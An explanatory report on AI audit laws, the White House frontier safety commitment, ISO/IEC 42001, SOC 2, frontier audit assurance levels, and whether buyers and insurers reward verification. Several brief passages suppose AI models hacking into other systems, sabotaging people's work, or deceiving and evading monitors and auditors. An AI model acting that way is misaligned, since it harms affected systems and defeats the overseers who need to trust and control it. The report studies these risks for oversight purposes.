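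The remaining benefit is probably small. Even without the new law, a developer could likely have offered a good audit as evidence of its care. The provision also refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result, so an injured person might cite an audit that had warned the developer about the fault that caused the harm. A company that expects lawsuits may still want an audit, mainly for its findings.

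The second law, AB 1405, restricts market access for auditors instead of AI developers. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must first join a state registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must meet independence rules, display their registration number in advertisements and sign a statement that they followed the law. The agency can remove those who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General. These requirements could make developers' audit reports more believable but also more expensive, since auditors will have to pay registration fees and compliance costs.

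An earlier Californian law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Signed in September 2025, it requires large developers of the most capable models to write, follow and publish a framework describing how they manage serious risks (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise. Government bodies gain powers to check what the companies claim. A developer that publishes its framework and follows it can sell its models without commissioning an outside audit.

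New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and Illinois has gone further. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access and the publication of results. Developers covered by the law must therefore arrange outside verification even if no customer asks for it. Before a release, a developer has to write its own transparency report but does not have to undergo a new audit.

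The Illinois law does not apply to the small vendor that sells an agent to banks, but it might help that vendor. If large developers have to publish the results of annual audits, the vendor can show its customers the results for its underlying model without having paid for the audit.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

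### The White House commitment

At the federal level there is a pledge in place of a law. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. (Statements from December list SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in its place.) As described by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the four-point plan covers:

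- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
- enough authority for the staff who oversee models to stop them from hacking into other systems;
- assessment by outside parties;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the company's progress.

The September text contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

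AI companies could keep their promise to hire auditors even if very little auditing takes place. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. An auditor hired in December could help write better standards, or could spend months without firm standards to audit against.

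The White House announced no penalties. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and, according to Duball, continues to oppose federal legislation on the subject. A company that misses a deadline may be embarrassed, but it can keep selling to all its customers. Signing also does not give the six companies access to a market that is closed to others. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and the commitment does not restrict their sales.

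By Spence's reasoning, buyers can learn little about which companies are careful from a promise that costs careful and careless companies about the same. The commitment may still affect the market indirectly. Six of the largest AI companies will be hiring auditors at once, which should help the auditing business grow, and other buyers could later ask for the resulting reports. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start.

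### When a safety commitment costs a customer

Seven months before Anthropic signed that pledge, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products because of a dispute over a different safety commitment. In July 2025, the company had won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, but the department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

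Anthropic refused to give up the two limits. The president issued his order on 27 February 2026, and the department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label also threatened Anthropic's sales to private firms, because it restricted defence contractors' use of the company's models in their military work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the president's order.

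Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. On 26 March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked them, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it heard the case. As of April, Anthropic could work with other agencies but remained shut out of defence contracts. Its signature on the September commitment shows that the White House was willing to deal with it again, but not that the department had lifted the designation.

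An audit would not have helped Anthropic, because the department objected to the limits themselves, not to the trustworthiness of the company's claims about its models. Proof that Anthropic enforced the limits strictly might have made the product less attractive. A customer may well turn down a product that refuses to do something the customer wants, whereas most safety work prevents things customers don't want either, such as a bank's agent leaking account details.

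The case involved one unusually powerful buyer and a political quarrel, so it is weak evidence about how other customers would react. It still means that a company should count the sales a safety commitment could lose as well as those it could win. In the earlier example, each bank was worth £40,000 a year in expected profit to the agent vendor, so a certificate that reopened sales to four banks was worth £160,000 a year. If the vendor also had to accept a limit on use that drove away one similar bank, the gain would fall to £120,000. Losing one customer worth £160,000 a year would cancel the gain entirely.

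## What private AI certificates and audits attest

Companies can legally sell most AI products without an outside check, so a seller that wants to give a hospital or bank independent evidence usually has to buy a private check. The main options are ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a SOC 2 report, and a frontier AI audit. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. For a SOC 2 report, accountants examine a company's controls over a service and its customers' data. A frontier AI audit is a newer and deeper examination of a company that builds the most capable models.

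| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 2 report | Frontier AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object examined** | How an organisation manages its AI work | Controls over a particular service | A developer's models, computing hardware and governance |
| **Evidence seen** | Policies, risk assessments, internal audits and other records | The company's description of its service, and tests of its controls | Non-public models, documents and staff interviews |
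| **Period covered** | The time of the audit, with later checks | A stated past period, commonly three to twelve months | A few weeks at the lowest level, continuous at the highest |
| **Issuer** | A certification body | A licensed accounting firm | Specialist evaluators |
| **How long it lasts** | Three years, with yearly checks | No expiry date, but buyers usually want a recent one | Until the system or company changes materially |
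| **Cost** | Quoted case by case, largely on auditors' time | Quoted case by case | Roughly $300,000 to several million dollars a year |

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system

A management system is the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run part of its work. To meet the ISO/IEC (2023) standard for AI management systems, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat the risks of its AI, and assess the effects its systems could have. It must also audit itself, have managers review the results, and correct any problems. Organisations that only use AI can apply the standard too, so a hospital could get the same certificate as the company that supplies its AI.

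Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard deals with risks and opportunities across an organisation, not the details of specific AI applications. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or a test that a model has to pass. Suppose one vendor's diagnostic assistant misses 5% of tumours and another's misses 20%. A certifier could pass both vendors if each had assessed the risk, decided how to treat it and kept the required records.

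The certificate can still lead to safety work, because a vendor that has never measured its product's errors may discover them while preparing for the audit. But the vendor decides which of its activities the management system covers, so a buyer needs to check that the product it wants is included.

Certifiers have had AI-specific rules since July 2025, when ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006. These rules cover auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, how long an audit should take, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. They add to the general rules for certifying management systems, which set the three-year certification cycle.

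### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) developed SOC 2 for companies that provide services to other companies. A SOC 2 examination produces a report, not a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out, although sellers often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) says that most companies selling software as a service are asked for a SOC 2 report during the sales process. Pierce's firm performs these examinations and may benefit from this claim, but if the claim is right, SOC 2 is already an informal condition of access to much of the software market.

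*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the parts of a Type 2 report:

- the company's description of its system;
- a written statement by its managers that the description is accurate, and that the controls were suitably designed and worked throughout the period;
- the auditor's opinion on those same points, with the tests performed and their results.

A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a given date.

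The auditor judges whether the company's controls give reasonable assurance that it kept its own commitments to customers. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". If a vendor has promised a hospital that only authorised staff can open patients' scans, the auditor might check whether the vendor closed the accounts of a sample of former employees.

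Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. A typical control would ensure that each scan reaches the right patient's file, but the AI could still misread the scan.

If part of the service runs on another company's systems, the vendor can leave that company's controls out of the examination. A hospital could receive a clean report that excludes the cloud provider or model developer that processes its scans. A report's reliability also depends on the auditor's work. AICPA & CIMA's *System and Organization Controls* carries a notice that the institute is looking into allegations about a vendor of SOC services.

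### What a frontier AI audit would add

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes examining the AI and its developer directly. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues, as Fortune (2026) put it, that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. It plans some pilot audits, but Brundage describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a research institute and not primarily an auditor.

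In Brundage and colleagues' definition of a frontier AI audit, a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Without the evaluation, a developer could pass by claiming very little, for example that it "thought about safety" before a release. The proposal covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art, and focuses on developers that keep their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) private.

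Auditors need non-public information because a public product shows only part of the risk. A chatbot that refuses to help with a cyberattack may be running on a model that could help if someone removed the safeguards, so auditors need to test a version without them. Developers also use some models only internally. Because developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the proposal would protect those details through nondisclosure agreements, monitored devices and work on the developer's premises.

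The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. For each, auditors would look at the developer's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might establish that the main chatbot is safe while missing an internal model with much broader permissions. The developer might relax a filter after the audit, or combine components that are safe separately into an unsafe agent. If the developer stores the model's weights insecurely, a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested in the public product.

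### The four assurance levels

The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. A high level does not mean the company is safe, since a thorough audit could conclude with great confidence that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length and access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Undisclosed systems; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
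| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months; some of the model's internal workings, sample training logs, incident records, staff from several teams | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years; full access to models, training data and safety-related communications | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; compromised hardware |
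| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

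AAL-3 auditors can investigate anything in the company and follow major decisions as they happen. Somebody other than the developer has to pay them. AAL-4 is for situations where the other side assumes the developer will cheat if it can, such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer get at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading ones soon move to AAL-2. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought the two higher levels might become possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

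They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Computing costs could raise these figures. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that one investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. OpenAI paid for the tokens. A large developer can easily afford such sums, but even an AAL-1 audit could use up most or all of a year's profit for the small vendor that sells agents to banks.

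Audit results would also need frequent renewal. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems, so they want the audit's status to drop automatically after a material change.

Frontier auditors also lack the established credentials that accountants and ISO certifiers have. After the White House commitment, Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, asked who audits the AI auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. California's plan to approve auditors could partly solve this problem.

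### Would audits become a normal part of market entry?

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to spread through competition. Once buyers relied on shared audits, audited developers would win more contracts, especially from governments and regulated industries. Insurers might also offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Other developers would seek audits to keep up, and audits would eventually become a normal part of entering the market.

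There is direct evidence from the AI industry that outside testers find faults which developers then fix. Predictions about how certification affects sales rest mostly on analogies with other industries. The closest analogy is Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation whose safety mark appears on 22 billion products a year. Such certification is voluntary, and it is worth paying for if customers avoid products without it.

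Law played a larger part in most of the other examples. European CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU safety rules, is a legal condition of sale for the products it covers. The United States made approval of new drugs mandatory after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation leaders supported federal safety rules in the 1920s because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without them. This is good evidence that safety can enlarge a market, but the rules also applied to competitors.

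Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that testing industries have often needed legal mandates to achieve full participation. They also warn that if only some developers get audits, the careful ones will bear a cost that their rivals avoid. The comparison with consumer products is also limited because an AI system can change after it is tested, while a toaster stays the same. The analogies show that buyers can come to expect certificates, but they are weak evidence that AI buyers will do so without a law.

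### A hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that flags possible tumours on chest scans. A small vendor built it on a frontier developer's model. The vendor has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, and the developer has passed an AAL-2 audit.

| The hospital's question | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | Frontier AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|
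| How many tumours will it miss in our patients? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Does the vendor protect our patients' scans? | Shows only that it has a process for managing AI risks | Yes, for the service and period covered | Covers the developer, not the vendor |
| Will it be available at three in the morning? | No answer | Covers uptime controls, if the vendor included availability | No answer |
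| Does the vendor look for and correct faults in its AI? | Shows that it has a process | Covers faults in its controls | Covers the developer, not the vendor |
| Could someone misuse the underlying model? | No answer | No answer | Yes, within the limits of AAL-2 |
| Will our doctors trust it too much? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

None of the three documents shows what matters most to patients, which is how well the assistant performs in their care. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier audits need to be combined with checks on how a system performs in particular high-risk settings. For the hospital, that means reviewing any medical device approval the assistant has and testing it on local patients.

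A single hospital's test may include too few tumours to measure the miss rate precisely. Suppose the hospital runs the assistant on 1,000 old scans, 50 of which showed a tumour, and the assistant finds 45 of them. It missed 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. If an outside laboratory ran the same test on scans from each of ten similar hospitals and again found a 10% miss rate, the range would narrow to about 7% to 13%. All ten hospitals could use the result, so this kind of verification might be more useful to them than any of the three documents.

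A hospital that asks only for a SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate gives the vendor a commercial reason to work on security and record-keeping, but much less reason to work on diagnosis. Both documents could stay the same even if the vendor halved the number of tumours its assistant misses, while better control over who can open patients' scans could improve the SOC 2 report.

### What frontier developers hold

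Anthropic lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports, and a certificate for ISO 27001, the equivalent management standard for information security. It also offers a configuration designed for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and the contract a hospital needs before sharing patient data with a supplier. The list applies to commercial products such as Claude for Work, so it would not cover a doctor who pasted a patient's results into a personal account.

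These credentials can help a company reach customers. *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) lists Claude for Enterprise as certified in April 2026 under TX-RAMP, part of the state's system for approving cloud services for its agencies. The document's product description cites the SOC 2 Type II assessment of the environment that hosts Claude. As with the federal security rules for suppliers, access depends on how a company protects data.

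Elsewhere, Anthropic describes its certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks" and lists them separately from the tests it runs on new models before release. That description is fair for ISO/IEC 42001, which applies to the framework and does not establish how a given model behaves.

Examinations of the models themselves have been narrower than the audits AVERI wants. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. Brundage and colleagues, a group that includes METR staff, count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI had outsiders critique its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, which makes it hard for a buyer to judge how independent or thorough the assessments were.

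Six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors by 31 December, and these auditors could go further. But a three-week AAL-1 review and a months-long AAL-2 audit would both seem to count as assessment by an outside party, so buyers will need to ask which one a developer commissioned.

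## Whether customers reward verified sellers

Buyers will care which audit a developer commissioned only if they want an audit at all. Many people say they would prefer a certified AI system, and in most experiments a label makes people more willing to use an AI system. The best evidence on how companies spend their own money comes from older certificates, for computer security and quality management.

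### Demand so far

After a 2026 summit on AI standards in Glasgow, Pratt described demand for independent assurance as "currently low" (*Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*). He gives four reasons: regulators haven't made their expectations clear, and organisations know little about what assurance can offer, know little about the risks of newer systems, and worry about exposing proprietary technology to outsiders. That worry could stop a vendor from getting an audit even when its customers want one. Partnership on AI, which co-hosted the summit, thinks pressure from purchasing departments and the public may persuade companies to open their systems, but says governments may also have to step in.

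At a workshop on AI assurance during the summit, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. When asked what would raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, such as public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for assured systems. The attendees were not a representative sample of AI buyers, and some would profit from a law that required audits, though people who sell a service don't usually exaggerate how few customers they have.

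Customers also buy most of their checks before a system goes into use. According to Pratt, monitoring after deployment is the service they request least, even though vendors often update their systems.

The UK government counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employs an estimated 12,500 people. Independent third parties make up a relatively small part of this market. The same government document also mentions an estimate of 161 British assurance firms, so the size of the industry depends a good deal on which firms are counted.

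The government says the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. At 15% a year, the market would reach only about £4.7 billion. The £18.8 billion estimate depends on Britain overcoming those barriers, so it isn't evidence that customers will want verification.

An auditor's income is a cost to the seller that hires it. If a law made every AI vendor buy an audit, the assurance market would grow sharply even if customers paid no more for audited products.

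Buyers have some reason to hesitate. The UK government admits that the quality of the services on sale is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Sellers may hesitate too. In a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an older certification scheme for computer security, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

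### What a label does to trust

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland who matched the population by age and gender. Each participant picked one low-stakes use of AI (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval). They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it.

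Participants then saw the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. They rated the same two systems again, imagining that each had earned the label.

| Average rating out of 100 | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high-stakes use | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high-stakes use | 52.9 | 61.3 |
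| Trust, low-stakes use | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low-stakes use | 71.5 | 76.1 |

By the usual statistical standards, these effects are small for the low-stakes uses and medium for the high-stakes ones. People trusted labelled AI with a diagnosis or a loan less than they trusted unlabelled AI with a playlist or a route. The survey had no comparison group that gave the ratings twice without seeing a label, so some participants may have raised their scores because they could tell what the researchers were testing.

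About 81% of respondents said they would prefer an AI system with a label, but only 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns. Interviews with 12 other people suggest why. The interviewees liked the criteria on security and data protection, but several wanted a measure of how often the system was right. One asked whether it was correct 99% of the time or 80%. Another complained that there are now some 20 labels for organic food, which shoppers can hardly tell apart. Only two of the 12 thought that "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. A label can therefore lead people to trust a system for qualities that nobody has checked.

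*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that used separate groups, which allow a cleaner comparison. In the first, 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages imagined applying for a job at a company that screened applications with a fictional AI system called MyJob. Half saw a certification label, which raised their intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised it by 2.2 points and a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by about 2.5.

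The third experiment is the best guide because its 846 participants were recruited to represent the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. The gain was much smaller there, with average intention to use the system rising from 3.40 without a label to 4.04 with one, so the typical participant who saw the label was neutral about using the system. The label helped about as much for song recommendations as for job applications, whereas Scharowski and colleagues found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

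Participants also rated a second system that had no label. Its average rating was 3.03 among those who saw a label on the first system and 3.32 among those who saw no labels. Labelling one system therefore raised its score by 0.64 and lowered the other's by 0.29, so nearly a third of the labelled system's advantage came from the other system's lower score. A vendor may welcome both effects, but only the first makes people more willing to use AI. The drop in the unlabelled system's score may also be smaller in real markets, because de Almeida and colleagues told participants that this system had not received a certification label, which few vendors would disclose.

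Reactions also depend on who issues the label. The Swiss interviewees wanted it to come from an independent body with no financial ties to the companies it assessed. In another online experiment, trust seals generally had no effect on trust, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued them.

Experts seem less ready than the public to trust a certificate. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, an AI vendor's summary of a 2026 study, describes interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. Both groups preferred independent certifiers, and only one lay user supported leaving certification to private companies. Lay users saw a certificate as a clear sign that they could trust a system, while experts wanted to know how rigorous the certification process was. Experts also wanted new checks whenever a system was updated, while lay users preferred yearly checks.

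Thirty interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the summary is second-hand. But a bank's risk department probably has more in common with the experts than with the lay users. If so, consumer surveys overstate how much a label would help a vendor that sells to banks.

A certificate's effect on trust may fade once people use the product. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, another of the vendor's summaries, describes an online study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using the system, participants trusted certified systems more than uncertified ones (3.53 versus 3.19). After using it, their trust depended mainly on how reliable it had been, and an unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified. A certificate could therefore help a seller win a first contract but do little to help renew it.

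### From trust to payment

Neither Scharowski and colleagues nor de Almeida and colleagues gave the systems a price, so their results show how people feel about certified AI but not what they would pay for it. Participants in the hiring experiments imagined being job applicants, but employers would pay for MyJob. A label that reassures applicants therefore earns the vendor money only if employers care what applicants think, for instance because good candidates are refusing to apply.

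Suppose a vendor of hiring software has 20 customers, each paying £10,000 a year, of which £4,000 is profit. If certification costs £30,000 a year, the vendor could recover it by charging each customer £1,500 more, provided none of them leaves, or by keeping the old price and finding eight more customers. An employer might trust the certified product more and still refuse to pay 15% extra for it. If the average rating rises from 53 to 61 out of 100, the vendor still can't tell whether eight more employers would sign, because the rise could come entirely from people who were going to buy anyway or from people who never will.

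To measure willingness to pay for certification, researchers would have to offer real buyers certified and uncertified versions of the same product at various prices and see how large the price difference can get before buyers switch to the uncertified one. The simulated AI market that Erlei and colleagues ran couldn't measure this because every system cost the same.

Studies of other products are more encouraging. Erlei and colleagues cite experiments in which buyers paid sizeable premiums for verified quality, and evidence that prominently displayed hygiene grades led diners to choose cleaner restaurants and that published ratings changed which health insurance plans people joined. But they caution that most of this research concerns products that are fairly simple to regulate. A diner can understand an A in a restaurant window much more easily than a bank can judge what an AI certificate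 covers.

### Which companies pay for SOC audits

SOC audits, the family of accountants' examinations that includes SOC 2, are better evidence than a survey because companies pay for them. No law explicitly requires these audits. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* used hand-collected reports and found that about 29% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had them.

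Companies that handle data for other businesses were the most likely to buy one. *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (Schoenfeld, 2020), an earlier version of the study, explains why with the example of Capital One. The bank stores customers' account balances with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The bank and its accountants need to know that those records are safe and accurate, but AWS can't let every customer inspect its systems without disrupting its own work. AWS therefore pays the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine 92 of its controls and gives the report to its customers.

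This is the shared assessment that advocates of AI audits have in mind, and here a market produced it without a direct mandate. The law still contributes indirectly, because customers' legal duties help create demand for suppliers' voluntary audits. American public companies must have their accounts audited, and a widely used framework for internal controls recommends that they get an independent report on any technology supplier that handles their data.

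That limits how far the comparison extends to AI. If a bank used an AI agent to calculate interest, its accountants would want evidence that the figures were right. They would have much less reason to ask whether the agent gives account holders misleading advice, since most of those mistakes would never show up in the bank's accounts. Demand for checks on how AI behaves would have to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator or the bank's own fear of complaints.

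Schoenfeld estimated that companies with SOC audits paid about $900,000 a year more in audit-related fees than similar companies without them, or about 70% more. At $300 an hour, that would buy 3,000 hours of an auditor's time. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported paying $6.2 million for SOC audits in 2018. Schoenfeld did not measure whether audited companies sold more.

If managers are rational and buy an audit only when it is worth the money, its benefits must at least equal the fee. This inference is reasonable, but a very large company can recover the fee by protecting a tiny share of its sales. AWS had about $26 billion in revenue and $7 billion in operating profit in 2018. At that margin, a $900,000 audit would pay for itself by protecting about one dollar in every 8,000 of sales. A purchase by a company that size gives a vendor with £1 million in revenue little assurance that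 an audit would pay off.

The benefits needn't come from extra sales. A company might save money by hosting one team of auditors instead of fifty, or by finding faults before they become expensive. Schoenfeld writes in the earlier version of the study that companies without a SOC audit may lose sales contracts, which fits the view that buyers require the report. But Schoenfeld did not count lost contracts, and managers may be paying for an audit mainly because their competitors have one.

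### Growth after ISO 9001 certification

The most relevant evidence on sales comes from ISO 9001, an older quality management standard. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it applies to a company's management system rather than to each product. David Levine and Michael Toffel compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't. *Harvard Business School Professor Discusses Importance of ISO Standards* (Chowdhury, 2012) reports that the adopters were more likely to survive and had faster growth in sales and employment.

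The interview with Toffel first appeared on a website sponsored by a certification business, but the comparison is a serious attempt to find out what happens to certified firms. The researchers compared certified firms with similar uncertified ones, rather than, for example, a large certified aerospace supplier with a small uncertified bakery.

Matching can't remove every difference, though, because companies choose whether to get certified. A firm with growing orders has more money for auditors and more to gain from impressing large customers. It may also have better managers, who would have increased sales with or without a certificate.

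Certified companies can grow faster than uncertified ones even if certification has no effect. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have strong order books and will grow by 10% next year, while the other 50 will grow by 2%, whether or not they are certified. If 40 of the strong companies and 10 of the weak ones apply and get certified, average growth will be 8.4% in the certified group and 3.6% in the uncertified group. The gap of almost five percentage points would come entirely from which companies applied. Matching companies by industry and past size wouldn't close it unless the researchers could also see the order books.

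If certified firms were already growing faster than similar firms before certification, the certificate probably explains less of their later growth. A jump in growth only after certification is stronger evidence that customers reward it, but the same pattern would appear if a firm applied because it expected a big order. Even then, the certificate secured the order if the customer would have refused to sign without it.

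A better test would use firms that got certified for reasons unrelated to their prospects, for example because a government paid the fee for firms chosen by lottery. Without such a test, the Californian results are good evidence that certified firms tend to do better, but weaker evidence that certification would help an AI vendor.

Certified firms can also have strong sales but little improvement in safety. Among the ISO 9001 adopters, injury rates fell slightly but total injury costs did not. The standard is about quality, so this doesn't mean it failed.

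### Contracts won and lost by AI developers

Neither the label experiments nor the research on older certificates tracks an AI developer's contracts, so neither measures how much new business verification brings in. A vendor could learn a lot from its own records by comparing buyers who asked for a certificate with those who didn't.

Suppose a vendor won 8 of its 40 bids last year, then got certified and won 12 of 40 this year. In each year, 10 of the buyers asked for a certificate. The vendor's wins among those buyers rose from zero to three, while its wins among the other 30 rose from eight to nine. The extra win among buyers who didn't ask probably came from a better product or from luck, so the certificate accounted for about three of the four extra wins. If no buyers had asked for a certificate, the vendor would have had little reason to renew it.

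The intrusions into outside systems that AI developers disclosed in summer 2026 raise the opposite question of whether customers leave when a developer's safety turns out to be worse than they thought. Total revenue is a poor guide because a developer in a fast-growing market can lose many customers and still end the year with higher revenue. Renewals are more informative. If 2% of a developer's business customers normally leave each month and 3% leave in the month after an incident, the incident may have driven away the extra 1%. But if an unaffected competitor's monthly departures rose from 2% to 2.5% over the same period, about half of the increase probably had another cause, such as a rival's new model.

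Counting departures would miss some customers' reactions. Customers on long contracts may have to wait to leave, and those that have built their software around one model may find switching too expensive. They might keep paying but give the AI fewer permissions, or postpone plans to use it for more sensitive work. If several developers have similar incidents, customers may see no safer company to move to.

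Even a clear loss of customers would show only that buyers punish failures. Testing whether verification protects a seller would require comparing audited and unaudited developers after similar incidents. An audit might help by showing customers that the developer had taken reasonable care. But it might also increase customers' disappointment, since participants in the bacteria study were more disappointed by an unreliable system when it came with a certificate.

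## Insurers and investors who ask for verification

A customer that requires insurance may indirectly require verification. Suppose a bank's contract requires the vendor of an AI agent to carry £5 million of cover for losses the agent causes, and the insurer refuses to cover the agent until an outside laboratory has tested it. The vendor then has to pay for testing to win the contract, even though the bank never asked for it.

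In the earlier example, each bank was worth £40,000 a year in expected profit. If four of the ten banks require the cover, £160,000 of that yearly profit depends on it. With a premium of £60,000 and testing at £50,000, the vendor gains £50,000 by complying. If only two banks require it, the vendor would lose £30,000 a year by complying and should give up on those two.

Insurers have their own financial reasons to ask for evidence. The Institute for Law & AI points out that lower risk lets an insurer charge less and win customers, and that once it has sold a policy, it gains from every accident the customer avoids.

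But the vendor may not need an audit if its ordinary policy already satisfies the bank. Many business policies use wording from before generative AI became common and don't mention it. Insurers call this silent cover. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen cites an industry estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. A vendor with such a policy can show the bank proof of insurance without anyone having examined the agent.

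An insurer might also accept the vendor's own answers without independent verification. Underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, now ask about AI governance before they offer cover. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, some insurers require customers to disclose how they use and govern AI, and the adequacy of that governance can affect whether the policy pays. This gives vendors a reason to do safety work, but they may be able to meet the condition by filling in a form. Even if an insurer offers a discount for audits, it may be too small to persuade a vendor to get one, since 20% off a £60,000 premium would save only £12,000.

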